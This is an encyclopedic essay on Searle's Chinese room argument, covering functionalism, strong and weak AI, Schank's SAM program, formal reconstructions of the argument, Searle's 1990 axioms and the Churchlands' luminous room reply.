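# The Chinese Room Argument and the Replies to It

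## What Searle was arguing against

The Chinese room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that a computer can understand language, or have a mind at all, just because it runs the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, devised it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rule book written in English. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person does not understand a word of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would understand no more than that person does.

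The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with 27 comments from other researchers and Searle's replies to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works. Part of the difficulty is that Searle was attacking both a general theory of what minds are and some confident claims about particular programs of the 1970s.

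### The mind as a program

The general theory is functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and not by the material that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this theory, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and efforts to make it stop. Nerve cells play that role in people, but an alien with a quite different organ in its head could also feel pain if its inner states had the same causal relations. Functionalists counted this as a merit of their theory.

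Computationalism is a more specific form of functionalism. Computationalists think that the causal roles that matter are steps in a computation, so that a mind is an information-processing system. A functionalist need not accept this, and could hold, for instance, that some of the relevant causal roles can't be captured by any program.

The slogan for the computational view is that mind is to brain as program is to hardware. The analogy depends on the fact that the same program can run on different physical materials. A program is a list of instructions for handling symbols, such as "if you find this mark, replace it with that one, then go to line 5." The list doesn't specify what the marks are made of or what carries out the instructions. For example, a child with a pencil and an electronic calculator using voltages can both add two long numbers column by column, carrying the one. A physical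 process implements a program if it has enough distinct states and moves between them reliably in the order the program specifies.

Searle borrowed an extreme example from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. A stone on a square of paper can serve as a 1, and an empty square as a 0. Such a machine would be extremely slow, but with enough paper and time it could run the same programs as an electronic computer.

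If running the right program is enough to have a mind, a psychologist can study the mind at the level of the program, without studying neurons. Searle thought this was the whole appeal of the approach, because nobody would bother with artificial intelligence if they had to understand the brain first. But the view also implies that the material doesn't matter, so a computer made of water buckets could be in pain if it performed the right computation. Critics asked whether anyone could seriously believe that. Gottfried Leibniz had raised a similar doubt long before, when he imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing on one another.

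### Strong and weak AI

Searle distinguished weak AI from strong AI. According to weak AI, the computer "gives us a very powerful tool" for studying the mind. Researchers can write a theory of memory or reading as a program and run it to find out whether the theory is coherent. Searle did not object to this view, at least for the purposes of the article.

Searle was arguing against strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and so literally understands and has other cognitive states. Strong AI also holds that, because the computer has these states, the programs do more than help test psychological explanations: "the programs are themselves the explanations." Searle treated the claim about machines and the claim about people together, but the first could be true without the second. A machine might understand stories by a method quite unlike ours, and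 its program would then explain nothing about human readers.

Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI does not concern ability, although many people now use "strong AI" for any machine of human-level ability. Strong AI, in his sense, could be false even if a computer outperformed every human in every examination. A supporter of weak AI need not predict that computers' abilities will remain limited.

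Searle could point to founders of artificial intelligence who appeared to hold the strong view. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings. Searle also quoted John McCarthy's 1979 remark that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He took the remark at face value, though it could also mean that talk of beliefs is just a convenient way of describing a thermostat. The claim by Newell and Simon is harder to read in this milder way, so it is better evidence that people actually defended strong AI.

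### Syntax, semantics and intentionality

The argument relies mainly on three technical terms. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, the computer can produce the answer "4" just by matching one string of shapes with another. A rule for doing this is a rule of syntax.

Semantics is meaning. It is a fact about the semantics of the shape "4" that it stands for the number four, and someone could follow the matching rule for years without learning this. From this example, Searle drew the broad conclusion that symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer, not that they have meanings it lacks information about. His critics have disputed this account of what happens in a running machine more than almost anything else he wrote.

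Intentionality is the property of being about something. Your belief that the hamburger is burnt is about the hamburger. A vague anxiety about nothing in particular is also a mental state, but it has no intentionality. Intentions are just one kind of intentional state, alongside beliefs and desires, so the word does not refer specifically to doing things intentionally.

Searle linked the three terms with another example, the belief that it is raining. Its content, the state of the weather it represents, makes it that belief, whatever language or sentence is used to express it. He thought that programs, in contrast, are defined entirely by their form. If he was right, a theory on which having a belief consists in running a program leaves out the content that defines the belief. A defender of computationalism will answer that content might arise from the right formal processes when they run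 in the right setting, and the definitions alone do not rule this out.

### Turing's test and his paper machine

Both the optimism Searle opposed and the device he used against it go back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's modern wording, we should count a computer as intelligent if it can pass for human in online chat. Turing expected that electronic computers would soon answer questions and hold conversations in English.

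The Turing test assesses a machine only by its output. Searle called it "unashamedly behavioristic", behaviourism being the doctrine that to have a mind is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. Functionalists care about the states between the question and the answer, so they can consistently say that two machines give identical answers but only one of them is thinking. Searle wanted to refute functionalism as well as show that the Turing test is a bad test, and doing the second would not be enough to do the first.

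Two years before the test, in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a "paper machine", a program in ordinary language that a person carries out with pencil and paper. He had already written similar instructions in English during the Second World War, for the clerks, then known as "computers", who worked on deciphering German military messages. The clerks did not need to know what their calculations were for.

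Turing wrote a paper machine, a set of instructions for a person to carry out by hand, that played chess. The person receives a string of characters, follows the instructions and writes down another string, such as "N-QB7". A chess player of the time would have read this as moving a knight to a particular square, but the person following the instructions need not know what it means or even have heard of chess. An opponent in the next room who saw only the moves could still reasonably think they came from a decent player.

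A human being can also run a program and, unlike other hardware, can be asked what they understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks who is playing in the chess case. It might be the person, the person together with the instructions and the paper, or nobody, if the arrangement only simulates a game. Turing's paper machine does not settle the question, and the same possible answers come up for Searle's room, which is a paper machine for Chinese conversation.

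### Schank's restaurant stories

Turing had made a forecast, but by the late 1970s some researchers were claiming that their programs already understood English. Searle examined Roger Schank's group at Yale because, he wrote, he knew it better than the others.

Schank's group was working on how readers understand stories, which leave out much of what happens and rely on readers to fill it in without noticing. Searle illustrated this with two short stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers will say no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither story mentions eating.

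Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people manage this with "scripts". In Bower's (1979) account of the theory, a script is a structure in memory that holds a person's general knowledge of a routine situation, such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist. It has standard roles and props. The restaurant script, for instance, has a customer, a menu, and a usual order of events from arriving to leaving.

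SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, was the Yale program that used such scripts. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975) describes how it answered questions. In one story, a hostess seated John and gave him a menu. He ordered lobster, "was served quickly", gave a large tip and left. When asked what John ate, SAM answered lobster, and when asked who paid the bill, it answered John, although the story mentions neither John eating nor a bill.

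SAM turned the story into a causal chain, in which each state makes the next action possible and each action leads to a new state. When the story skipped a step, SAM filled the gap from its stored restaurant script. For example, the story went from the serving of the lobster to the tip, so SAM added the customer eating and asking for the check. When the story did not say who did something, SAM used the script's default, such as the waiter bringing the food.

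The program answered "why" questions using a small diagram of goals, with eating at the top and steps such as ordering, paying and leaving below it. To explain an action, it looked up the goal that came next. If asked why John paid the bill, it would answer that he paid so he could leave.

When asked "Did the waiter give John a menu?", SAM gave its most human-sounding reply, "No, the hostess gave John a menu." A plain "no" would have been correct but unhelpful. Lehnert explained that in the script somebody always gives the customer a menu, but who does so can vary. The program therefore treated the giver's identity as the point of the question and corrected it.

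The script also had side branches for common mishaps. If John left after hearing that he must wait an hour for a table, SAM could give the wait as his reason. Searle's burnt hamburger seems to be a similar mishap. The program had little information for interpreting events outside its scripts. If a chair collapses under John and he sues the restaurant, a reader sees the connection at once. Lehnert classed this as a case that scripts could not handle, and called the general problem of recognising unusual events far from resolved.

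Searle was willing to suppose that the programmers succeed completely and that nobody can tell the program's answers from a native speaker's. He could easily have attacked SAM for being so narrow instead. His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus might have done so, having argued since a 1965 report that formal rules could not capture key features of human mental life. Searle added that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. It would apply equally to Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, or to any other computer simulation of human mental powers.

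The Yale group's claims varied in strength. Lehnert wrote that SAM "models processes in story understanding", which a supporter of weak AI could accept. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, made the stronger claim that SAM was "capable of using scripts to understand". Two years later, in *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding*, they wrote that people and machines, "each in their own way", face a common problem in making sense of what they are told. In *Plans*, a chapter of that book, they allowed that if all stories were made of scripts, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge, but pointed out that nobody could supply a script for every story.

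None of this amounts to a worked-out doctrine about minds, as Searle partly acknowledged in a note saying he did not mean that Schank himself was committed to the strong claims. He attributed them to "partisans of strong AI", who took the program's answers as proof that the machine understood the story and that the program explained how people understand stories.

Schank also showed some inconsistency about whether the computer or the program understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a paper he published in 1978. Its title credits the group's computer, a physical machine, with understanding, but in the body of the paper the program, SAM, "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". The difference hardly matters to an engineer describing a working system, but it matters a great deal to Searle's argument, because he puts a person in the computer's place.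 If the claim is that the computer understands, a person who does the computer's job and understands nothing looks like a counterexample. But if the claim is about the program, or about something the program creates when it runs, it is much less clear that the person's ignorance counts against it.

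## The room and the inference drawn from it

Searle meant the room as a test that anyone could apply to a theory of mind. The test is to imagine what it would be like if your own mind worked on the principles proposed for all minds. Schank's program matches strings of symbols against other strings, so Searle imagined doing the matching himself, by hand, in a language he didn't know.

### Three batches of Chinese

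The operator is locked in a room. He speaks English but no Chinese, and he isn't even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. Finally, they give him a third batch with more English rules, which connect it to the other two and tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he receives. He can apply all the rules just by recognising shapes.

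Unknown to the operator, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the shapes he hands back "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program". These are the parts of Schank's system, with a person in place of the computer. Searle later simplified the setup, and in his version for Scientific American (1990) the operator has baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book.

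Searle gave no sample rules, but a toy case is easy to make up. Suppose the first batch is the strip 坐点吃付, the second is 汉堡焦了他走了, and the third is 他吃了汉堡吗. The rule book has four rules:

1. If the third strip contains 吃 and ends in 吗, go to rule 2. Otherwise go to rule 4.
2. Look for 焦 in the second strip. If you find it, copy out 没吃 and stop. Otherwise go to rule 3.
3. Look for 吃 in the first strip. If you find it, copy out 吃了 and stop. Otherwise go to rule 4.
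4. Copy out 不知道 and stop.

The operator finds 吃 in second place on the third strip and 吗 at the end, so he goes to rule 2. He finds 焦 in third place on the second strip, copies out 没吃 and pushes it under the door. In the story, the hamburger was burnt and the man left. A Chinese reader outside has asked whether the man ate the hamburger, and 没吃 means that he didn't.

If the story had not contained 焦, rule 3 would have sent the operator to the first strip, which lists sitting down, ordering, eating and paying, and he would have answered that the man ate. SAM filled gaps similarly. But if the story said that the hamburger was *not* burnt, the operator would still find 焦 and give the wrong answer, and he would have no way of noticing. Giving the flawless answers that Searle supposed would require a much larger rule book.

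Searle also included what amounts to a control. The people outside hand in stories and questions in English too, and the operator answers these by reading them. Someone who sees only the answers would find the Chinese and English ones equally good. But the operator knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and doesn't know that 汉堡 does. He can understand stories, since he understands the English ones, so his trouble with the Chinese can't be that he is stupid or has no mind. Running the Chinese program has not enabled him to understand the Chinese stories as well.

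### From the operator to the computer

Searle drew his conclusion in a few lines. He would understand nothing of the Chinese stories, the computer has nothing that he lacks, and so the computer understands nothing either. He added that critics could give him any program they liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument as a short refutation, which comes to this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
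2. The operator could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The first premise covers everything that runs the program, so a single exception is enough to refute it. *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (Harnad, 2001) explains the problem with narrowing the premise to say that electronic computers running the program understand but people running it don't. On the computational view the hardware makes no difference, so either all the systems running the program understand or none do. A supporter of strong AI who answers that the computer is the right kind of hardware and Searle the wrong kind has admitted that the hardware matters, and has given up the theory.

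It is harder to say what runs the program in the room. The operator carries out the steps, but so does the processor in an ordinary computer, and we usually say that the whole computer, including its memory, runs the program. If the operator runs the program, his ignorance of Chinese is the exception Searle needs to the claim that whatever runs the right program understands. If the operator, rule book and paper run it together, his ignorance is a fact about only one part, and Searle must still show that nothing else in the room, nor the whole arrangement, understands Chinese. He tried to supply this step by having the operator memorise the rule book.

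Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, located this step by writing the story out as a nine-line argument. The first six lines describe the room and the operator's fluent performance. The seventh, the important one, is that if all six can be true together, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer pointed out that the story supports only the weaker conclusion that the operator lacks the mental states of a native speaker. To reach the general conclusion, Searle must add that if the operator lacks them, syntax is never sufficient. Searle sometimes treated it as a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient, but that is what he was supposed to be proving.

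Shaffer thought the added premise was false. He asked readers to imagine a world much like ours in which, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. An operator in that world might understand nothing only because his symbols and rules were not yet rich enough. Searle's story doesn't rule out such a world, and ours might be one. So a critic need not insist that the room understands Chinese, and Shaffer thought that insisting on it would beg the question in the other direction.

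I doubt that this gets as far from the older replies as Shaffer hoped, because Searle lets his critics choose the program.

If the operator is given the richest program available, either he understands Chinese or something other than him does. Nute replied to Shaffer that his argument misreads the range of cases the key premise covers. Feng Shuyi (冯书怡, 2020), in *模态版中文屋论证研究*, agreed with Nute about the misreading but found that neither he nor Shaffer had given enough reason to decide whether the Chinese Room argument has the logical hole Shaffer alleges.

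The well-known replies to Searle break the argument at different places:

| Reply | Step its defenders reject | What they hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | From "the operator does not understand" to "nothing does" | The whole arrangement might understand |
| Virtual mind | The same step | The running program might create a mind that understands |
| Robot | From this computer to every computer | A computer with sensors and limbs might understand |
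| Brain simulator | From this program to every program | A program that copies a speaker's neurons might understand |
| Other minds | That we may deny understanding despite perfect answers | We credit other people with understanding on the same evidence |
| Intuition | That the operator clearly fails to understand | Our reactions to such a strange case are unreliable |

A few critics attack the second premise on other grounds. Sprevak (2007), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to the assumption that any system, such as a person in a room, can run any program.

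### Damper's version

The second premise is about what *could* happen, since nobody has ever run such a program by hand. Robert Damper, a computer scientist at Southampton, therefore rebuilt the argument in 2006 using modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. He took over a general pattern for thought experiments from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, set out the result as five statements:

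1. S: strong AI is true.
2. S → □I: if strong AI is true, then I is necessarily true.
3. (I ∧ C) □→ W: if I and C were both true, W would be true.
4. ¬◇W: W is impossible.
5. ◇C: C is possible.

C is the scenario in which Searle runs the program by hand and passes for a native speaker. W is the proposition that Searle understands Chinese. The argument works only if I is the principle that whatever implements the program understands Chinese. The five statements are supposed to be inconsistent, so at least one has to be rejected. Searle rejects the first of the five, and his critics can be classified by which of the others they reject.

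Mulder and Muller proved that the five statements are consistent. On the standard account, an "if it were" statement counts as true by default when its "if" part holds only in possibilities too remote to be relevant. The scenario could then be possible, the third statement true by default, and W still impossible. They restored the contradiction by adding the premise that if I and C could both be true, and W would be true if they were, then W is possible too. This small addition matters to anyone who thinks the room is possible only in a very remote sense.

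The fourth statement also needs care. Searle could have taken Chinese lessons, so it isn't impossible in any ordinary sense for him to understand Chinese. He has to rule out understanding that comes from running the program, which is the point in dispute. The formal version shows where the disagreements lie but doesn't settle them.

### Explaining human understanding

Searle also disputed the claim that the program explains how people understand stories, though more cautiously. If the program can run without any understanding, it can't be a complete explanation. Supporters of strong AI told him that when he understands English he is doing the same kind of thing as the operator does with Chinese, or more of it. Searle called this incredible but admitted that he had "not demonstrated that this claim is false". He accepted as "an empirical possibility" that Schank's program is part of the explanation,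 but complained that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

This is a complaint about missing evidence, and the room adds little to it. Petrol alone cannot move a car, but it is still part of the explanation of how the car moves. Harnad accepted Searle's argument against the view that understanding is nothing but computation, but thought Searle had concluded too much, because a running program could be one component of a system that understands.

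### Degrees of understanding

Searle's critics also argued that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands something is often a matter for decision rather than simple fact. Searle replied, "Of course, of course." He understood stories in English, less well in French, less well still in German, and not at all in Chinese. His argument needed only clear cases of understanding and of not understanding, and he took the operator to be a clear case of not understanding.

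Searle wrote that a computer's understanding, in the literal sense, is "zero," whereas his own understanding of German is partial. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but Searle took this as a metaphor in which people extend their own purposes to their tools. If Schank's computers understood stories only in the way the door understands its instructions, he wrote, the issue would not be worth discussing.

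Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, questioned whether the room is a clear case of manipulating rules without understanding. He had learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He took the idea partly from Schank's colleague Abelson, who had asked in his 1980 comment on Searle when a person passes from merely manipulating rules to understanding. Damper added that people would not have argued about the room for so long if it were a clear case.

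The comparison has two weaknesses. As Damper acknowledged, a schoolchild has a teacher and knows that there is a problem to solve, while the operator doesn't know that he is answering questions. Also, much of the debate has been about whether something *other* than the operator understands, and people can disagree about that while agreeing that he understands nothing. Searle's "zero" is harder to defend for the computer than for the operator. The operator can report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but Searle's claim about the computer relies on an inference from the operator's case, including the step that Shaffer questioned.

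### Machines that think

Searle accepted that machines can think. At the end of the article he asked whether a machine could think and answered "obviously, yes. We are precisely such machines." He thought a man-made machine could too, if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours, and perhaps even if its chemistry were quite different, which he regarded as an empirical matter. He even agreed that a digital computer could think, because a brain can be described as running any number of programs, and brains think. He denied only that something could think *solely* because it was running the right program.

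Searle agreed that the brain is a physical mechanism and that engineers may one day build an artificial one, so neither point counts against him.

### Publication

Before publishing the example, Searle tried it on researchers in artificial intelligence, and he labelled each of their replies with the universities where he had heard it. Zenon Pylyshyn, an associate editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, secured the paper for the journal in 1979. Harnad, the editor, recalled that he took it for one more tedious "Granny Objection" to the idea that we are computers. He also recalled that it then had a different title, which all three men had since forgotten. The referees were favourable, and the journal sent the paper to a hundred potential commentators around the world before printing it. The article took up eight pages, and the commentaries and Searle's replies filled another thirty-three.

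The debate had grown sharper by 1982, when Searle, in a review, called his opponents' "mental gymnastics" "truly extraordinary". The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that twenty-seven eminent people had responded to Searle, by Searle's own count, yet Searle seemed unable to consider that he might be missing a point.

In the 1980s, Harnad defended Searle on an internet discussion group against what he considered bad objections, though he believed he was Searle's opponent. Searle eventually wrote to tell him that they agreed on the essential point. In 2001, Harnad estimated that the overwhelming majority of those who had written about the argument thought it was wrong, including many who agreed that computers can't understand. Feng described a similar situation almost twenty years later, with critics still disagreeing about where the mistake lay.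 She attributed this disagreement to the fact that Searle had originally presented a thought experiment, which each critic must first turn into an argument. Searle published his own version of that argument in 1990, deriving his conclusion from four axioms.

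## The argument restated as axioms

Scientific American printed the new version in January 1990, together with a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers at the University of California, San Diego. Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, relied on four axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
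4. Brains cause minds.

Searle derived conclusion 1, "Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds," from the first three axioms. This amounts to denying strong AI. He then used axiom 4 to derive three more conclusions. Anything else that causes minds needs causal powers at least equal to those of brains (conclusion 2). An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and couldn't do so just by running a program (conclusion 3). Human brains don't produce minds just by running a program either (conclusion 4).

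A is sufficient for B if A guarantees B, and constitutive of B if B consists in A. Being a grandmother, for instance, is sufficient for being a parent, but being a parent does not consist in being a grandmother. According to strong AI, running the right program is both sufficient for and constitutive of having a mind, so it guarantees a mind because having a mind is nothing more than running such a program.

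Searle thought axioms 1 and 2 needed little defence. He illustrated axiom 1 with Turing's early theory of computers, in which a rule might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The programmer can let the marks stand for anything. For axiom 2 he pointed to his own thoughts about the last presidential election. Certain words go through his mind, and they are about the election only because he gives them a meaning.

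### From the axioms to conclusion 1

Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, rebuilt the derivation as sympathetically as he could before criticising it. He supposed that some program guarantees that any machine running it is thinking about Vienna. By axiom 2, the machine must have an internal state that is about Vienna. By axiom 1, programming a machine only relates its internal states to one another by rules, which gives them a syntax. So relating the states by rules would be enough to make one of them about Vienna, which axiom 3 rules out.

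The same reasoning applies to any thought and any program, so no program is sufficient for a mind. No program is constitutive of a mind either, since having a mind can't consist in running a program that something mindless could also run.

There is a small gap in the wording, because axiom 2 is only about human minds and conclusion 1 is about minds in general. Searle left out "human" in other versions, and little depends on it. The phrase "by itself" in axiom 3 causes more trouble, as Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, showed by translating the argument into logical notation. In his simplest translation, P stands for "is a program", F for "is formal", M for "is a mind" and S for "has semantics":

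1. ∀x(Px → Fx): every program is formal.
2. ∀x(Mx → Sx): every mind has semantics.
3. ¬∀x(Fx → Sx): not everything formal has semantics.
4. So ¬∀x(Px → Mx): not every program is a mind.

This inference is invalid, because an argument with the same form has true premises and a false conclusion: every square is a rectangle, every rhombus has four equal sides, and not every rectangle has four equal sides, so not every square is a rhombus. In fact every square is a rhombus, because all squares have four equal sides even though some rectangles don't. Similarly, the programs that interest supporters of strong AI might have meaning even though the uninterpreted symbols in logic classes don't.

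The derivation therefore works only if axiom 3 is a claim about every syntax: no set of formal relations among symbols, however elaborate, guarantees that any of them means anything. Hauser gave a second translation along these lines. Here □ means "necessarily", Q can be any property, and P is now the property of running the right program:

1. F(P): running the program is a formal property.
2. □∀x(Mx → Sx): necessarily, every mind has semantics.
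3. ∀Q(F(Q) → ¬□∀x(Qx → Sx)): no formal property guarantees semantics.
4. So ¬□∀x(Px → Mx): running the program does not guarantee a mind.

This version is valid. Since running the program is a formal property, something could run it and have no semantics. That thing would have no mind, so running the program doesn't guarantee one.

This guarantee, however, has to hold in every possible circumstance, including those with different laws of nature. Hauser gave the example of beheading, which is enough to kill a person in practice, though not as a matter of logic. Running a program might likewise produce a mind in our world, by natural law, without doing so in every possible world.

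This affects Shaffer's objection that meaning might emerge, by a law of nature, from rich enough syntax. Searle could accept that such a world is possible and answer that syntax produces meaning there only with the help of the law, so not by itself. Conclusion 1 would still hold, but it would leave open whether actual computers have minds. Searle knew that his target was narrow. He explained that strong AI is the view that computers with the right programs must be thinking, "because that is all there is to thinking," and not just that they might be.

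### Formal programs and physical machines

Axiom 1 is also ambiguous. It could mean that a running program has only formal properties, or that programmers specify programs formally, in terms of symbols and rules alone.

A machine running a program has physical properties as well as formal ones. Searle's computers, for example, gave off heat, hummed and sometimes made crunching sounds. But the derivation requires only that programs are formally specified. Strong AI allows any hardware, so a machine only has to fit a program's formal specification to run it. If fitting such a specification never guarantees meaning, then running a program never guarantees a mind.

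It doesn't follow that any particular computer lacks a mind, since it might have one because of some physical property that the specification leaves out. Searle agreed that logic does not rule out a computer giving off consciousness as it gives off heat, but he thought the idea scientifically "out of the question".

Hauser rejected axiom 1 even as a claim about specifications. A program stored on a diskette has the same syntax as the copy a computer is executing, but nobody thinks the diskette has a mind. The two copies differ in that one is running, which is not a difference in syntax. So running a program is not a purely formal property.

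Searle could repair the derivation by counting the orderly succession of symbols as part of the syntax. The operator carries out the steps in order, so the thought experiment already covers a running program. But axiom 3 would then be about symbols that cause one another, and it is much less obvious that these can't have meaning.

Melnyk raised a related objection to Searle's account of running a program, which concerns only how a machine's states follow one another. He conceded that the argument probably works on that account. On a different account, a state might count as a particular input only if it depended on something outside the machine, such as red objects. Programming would then involve more than syntax, and Melnyk found no good reason in Searle's work to prefer the narrower account.

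### What supports axiom 3

Searle introduced axiom 3 as "the point that the Chinese room demonstrated." But as Shaffer pointed out, the operator's ignorance of Chinese doesn't by itself establish anything so general.

Hauser noticed that if the thought experiment succeeds, Searle doesn't need axiom 3. The rule book is a program. If running it doesn't guarantee semantics, and every mind has semantics, then running it doesn't guarantee a mind. This shorter argument is valid and doesn't mention syntax. Yet when critics challenged the thought experiment, Searle sometimes answered that it rested on the logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Hauser objected that this was circular, because the thought experiment was also Searle's evidence for that axiom.

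Melnyk offered two examples, neither involving the room, to support the claim that syntax does not determine meaning. Someone could learn all the rules for combining Russian words, and so recognise every grammatical sentence, without knowing what a single word means. This might show only what the learner can work out, so Melnyk added an example from logic. A student can let the letter F in a formula stand for "is a fish" one day and "is French" the next, while the rules for building and deriving formulas stay the same, so the syntax does not determine what F means. This is good evidence about symbols on paper, but unlike these, the symbols in a running computer cause things to happen.

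Searle also remarked that axiom 3 is "at one level" true "by definition", because formal elements have no intrinsic meaning and mental contents do. But a definition can't settle the dispute. If "syntax" refers to a way of describing things that leaves out their meaning, axiom 3 is true as a claim about descriptions, but the thing described could still have a meaning. Similarly, a description of molecules in motion need not mention heat, even though the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. If "syntax" instead refers only to things that have no meaning of their own, axiom 3 is still true, but axiom 1 now includes the claim that running programs have no meaning of their own, which supporters of strong AI deny.

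Searle allowed that people might define "syntax" and "semantics" differently, and this has led to some confusion. Rapaport's *Yes, She Was!* (2010) defends his theory of "syntactic semantics" against the charge that he and Searle were talking about different things because they used the two words differently.

### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They also doubted that classical AI, which relied on explicit rules for manipulating symbols, would ever produce a thinking machine. Their reasons were practical. Classical programs were very slow at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects, and networks modelled on the brain looked more promising. But they denied that Searle was entitled to assume axiom 3.

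Classical AI was based on the hypothesis that the right internal "dance of syntactic elements", properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same cognitive states that people have. Assuming axiom 3 means assuming that this hypothesis is false. Churchland and Churchland thought Searle was begging the question, because the axiom is almost identical to conclusion 1 and was "already carrying 90 percent of the weight" of it.

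The premises of any valid argument jointly contain its conclusion, so some overlap between them is normal. But a supporter of strong AI who accepts axioms 1 and 2 must already reject axiom 3, so Searle has to give them an independent reason to believe it. He offered the Chinese room as that reason. The Churchlands responded with a thought experiment that has the same form but a false conclusion.

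| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have semantics | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics | Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance |
| Conclusion 1 | Programs are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light |

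The physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Churchland and Churchland imagined a critic raising the argument in the right-hand column soon afterwards, before people appreciated how closely light behaves like these waves. To support axiom 3, the critic describes a man in a dark room holding a bar magnet or a charged object. If the man pumps it up and down, Maxwell's theory implies that electromagnetic waves will spread out from it and light the room. But anyone who has played with magnets knows that the room will stay dark. The critic finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

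Maxwell could object that the man is pumping too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Visible light oscillates roughly 500 trillion times a second, while a man can pump his arm perhaps once in that time. The critic will reply that frequency is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything essential to light on Maxwell's own theory.

Maxwell could then insist that the room really is full of light, but light too faint for anyone to see. The Churchlands thought he would be right. At one stroke a second, the waves would be about 300,000 kilometres long, while those of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and they would also be much too weak for the eye to detect. But in the 1860s Maxwell's audience would have laughed at him, since anyone could see that the room was pitch-black.

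That leaves Maxwell to reply that axiom 3 is false and begs the question, however plausible it seems. He can add that the dark room is no evidence either way about the nature of light, and that only research into whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does can settle the matter. The Churchlands recommended that defenders of classical AI give the same answer. They pointed out that intelligent people had been wrong about this sort of thing before. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could by themselves be sound.

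The example shows that a premise like axiom 3 can seem undeniable and have a vivid demonstration behind it, yet still be false. It doesn't make it likely that syntax is sufficient for semantics. The two rooms differ in that the magnet does produce faint electromagnetic waves, whereas the Churchlands did not believe that the Chinese room contains faint understanding. But they needed only the weaker point that the room's apparent lack of understanding is weak evidence about what symbol manipulation could do in other systems.

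### Searle's answer

Later in his article, Searle replied that the cases are not analogous. The electromagnetic account of light is "a causal story right down to the ground", about physical waves with physical effects. Formal symbols, he argued, have no physical powers and, as symbols, can only cause the next step in the program when the machine is running. He saw no need to wait for further research into 0s and 1s, because their only relevant properties are abstract and already well known.

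The Churchlands might answer that the symbols in a real computer are physical, for example voltages. Searle can also reply to this, because strong AI holds that the machine's physics is irrelevant, so its supporters can't appeal to it. Syntax is either abstract, in which case it has no causal powers, or physical, in which case the analogy with light no longer helps strong AI.

This leaves out the possibility that what matters is a pattern of causes and effects that many different materials could carry. Such a pattern exists only when something is happening, so it is more than an abstract text, but it is not tied to one kind of physics. Searle came close to granting this when he allowed that symbols cause the next step in a running machine. The Churchlands wanted to leave open whether such a pattern could give symbols a meaning, and Searle's answer does not settle the question.

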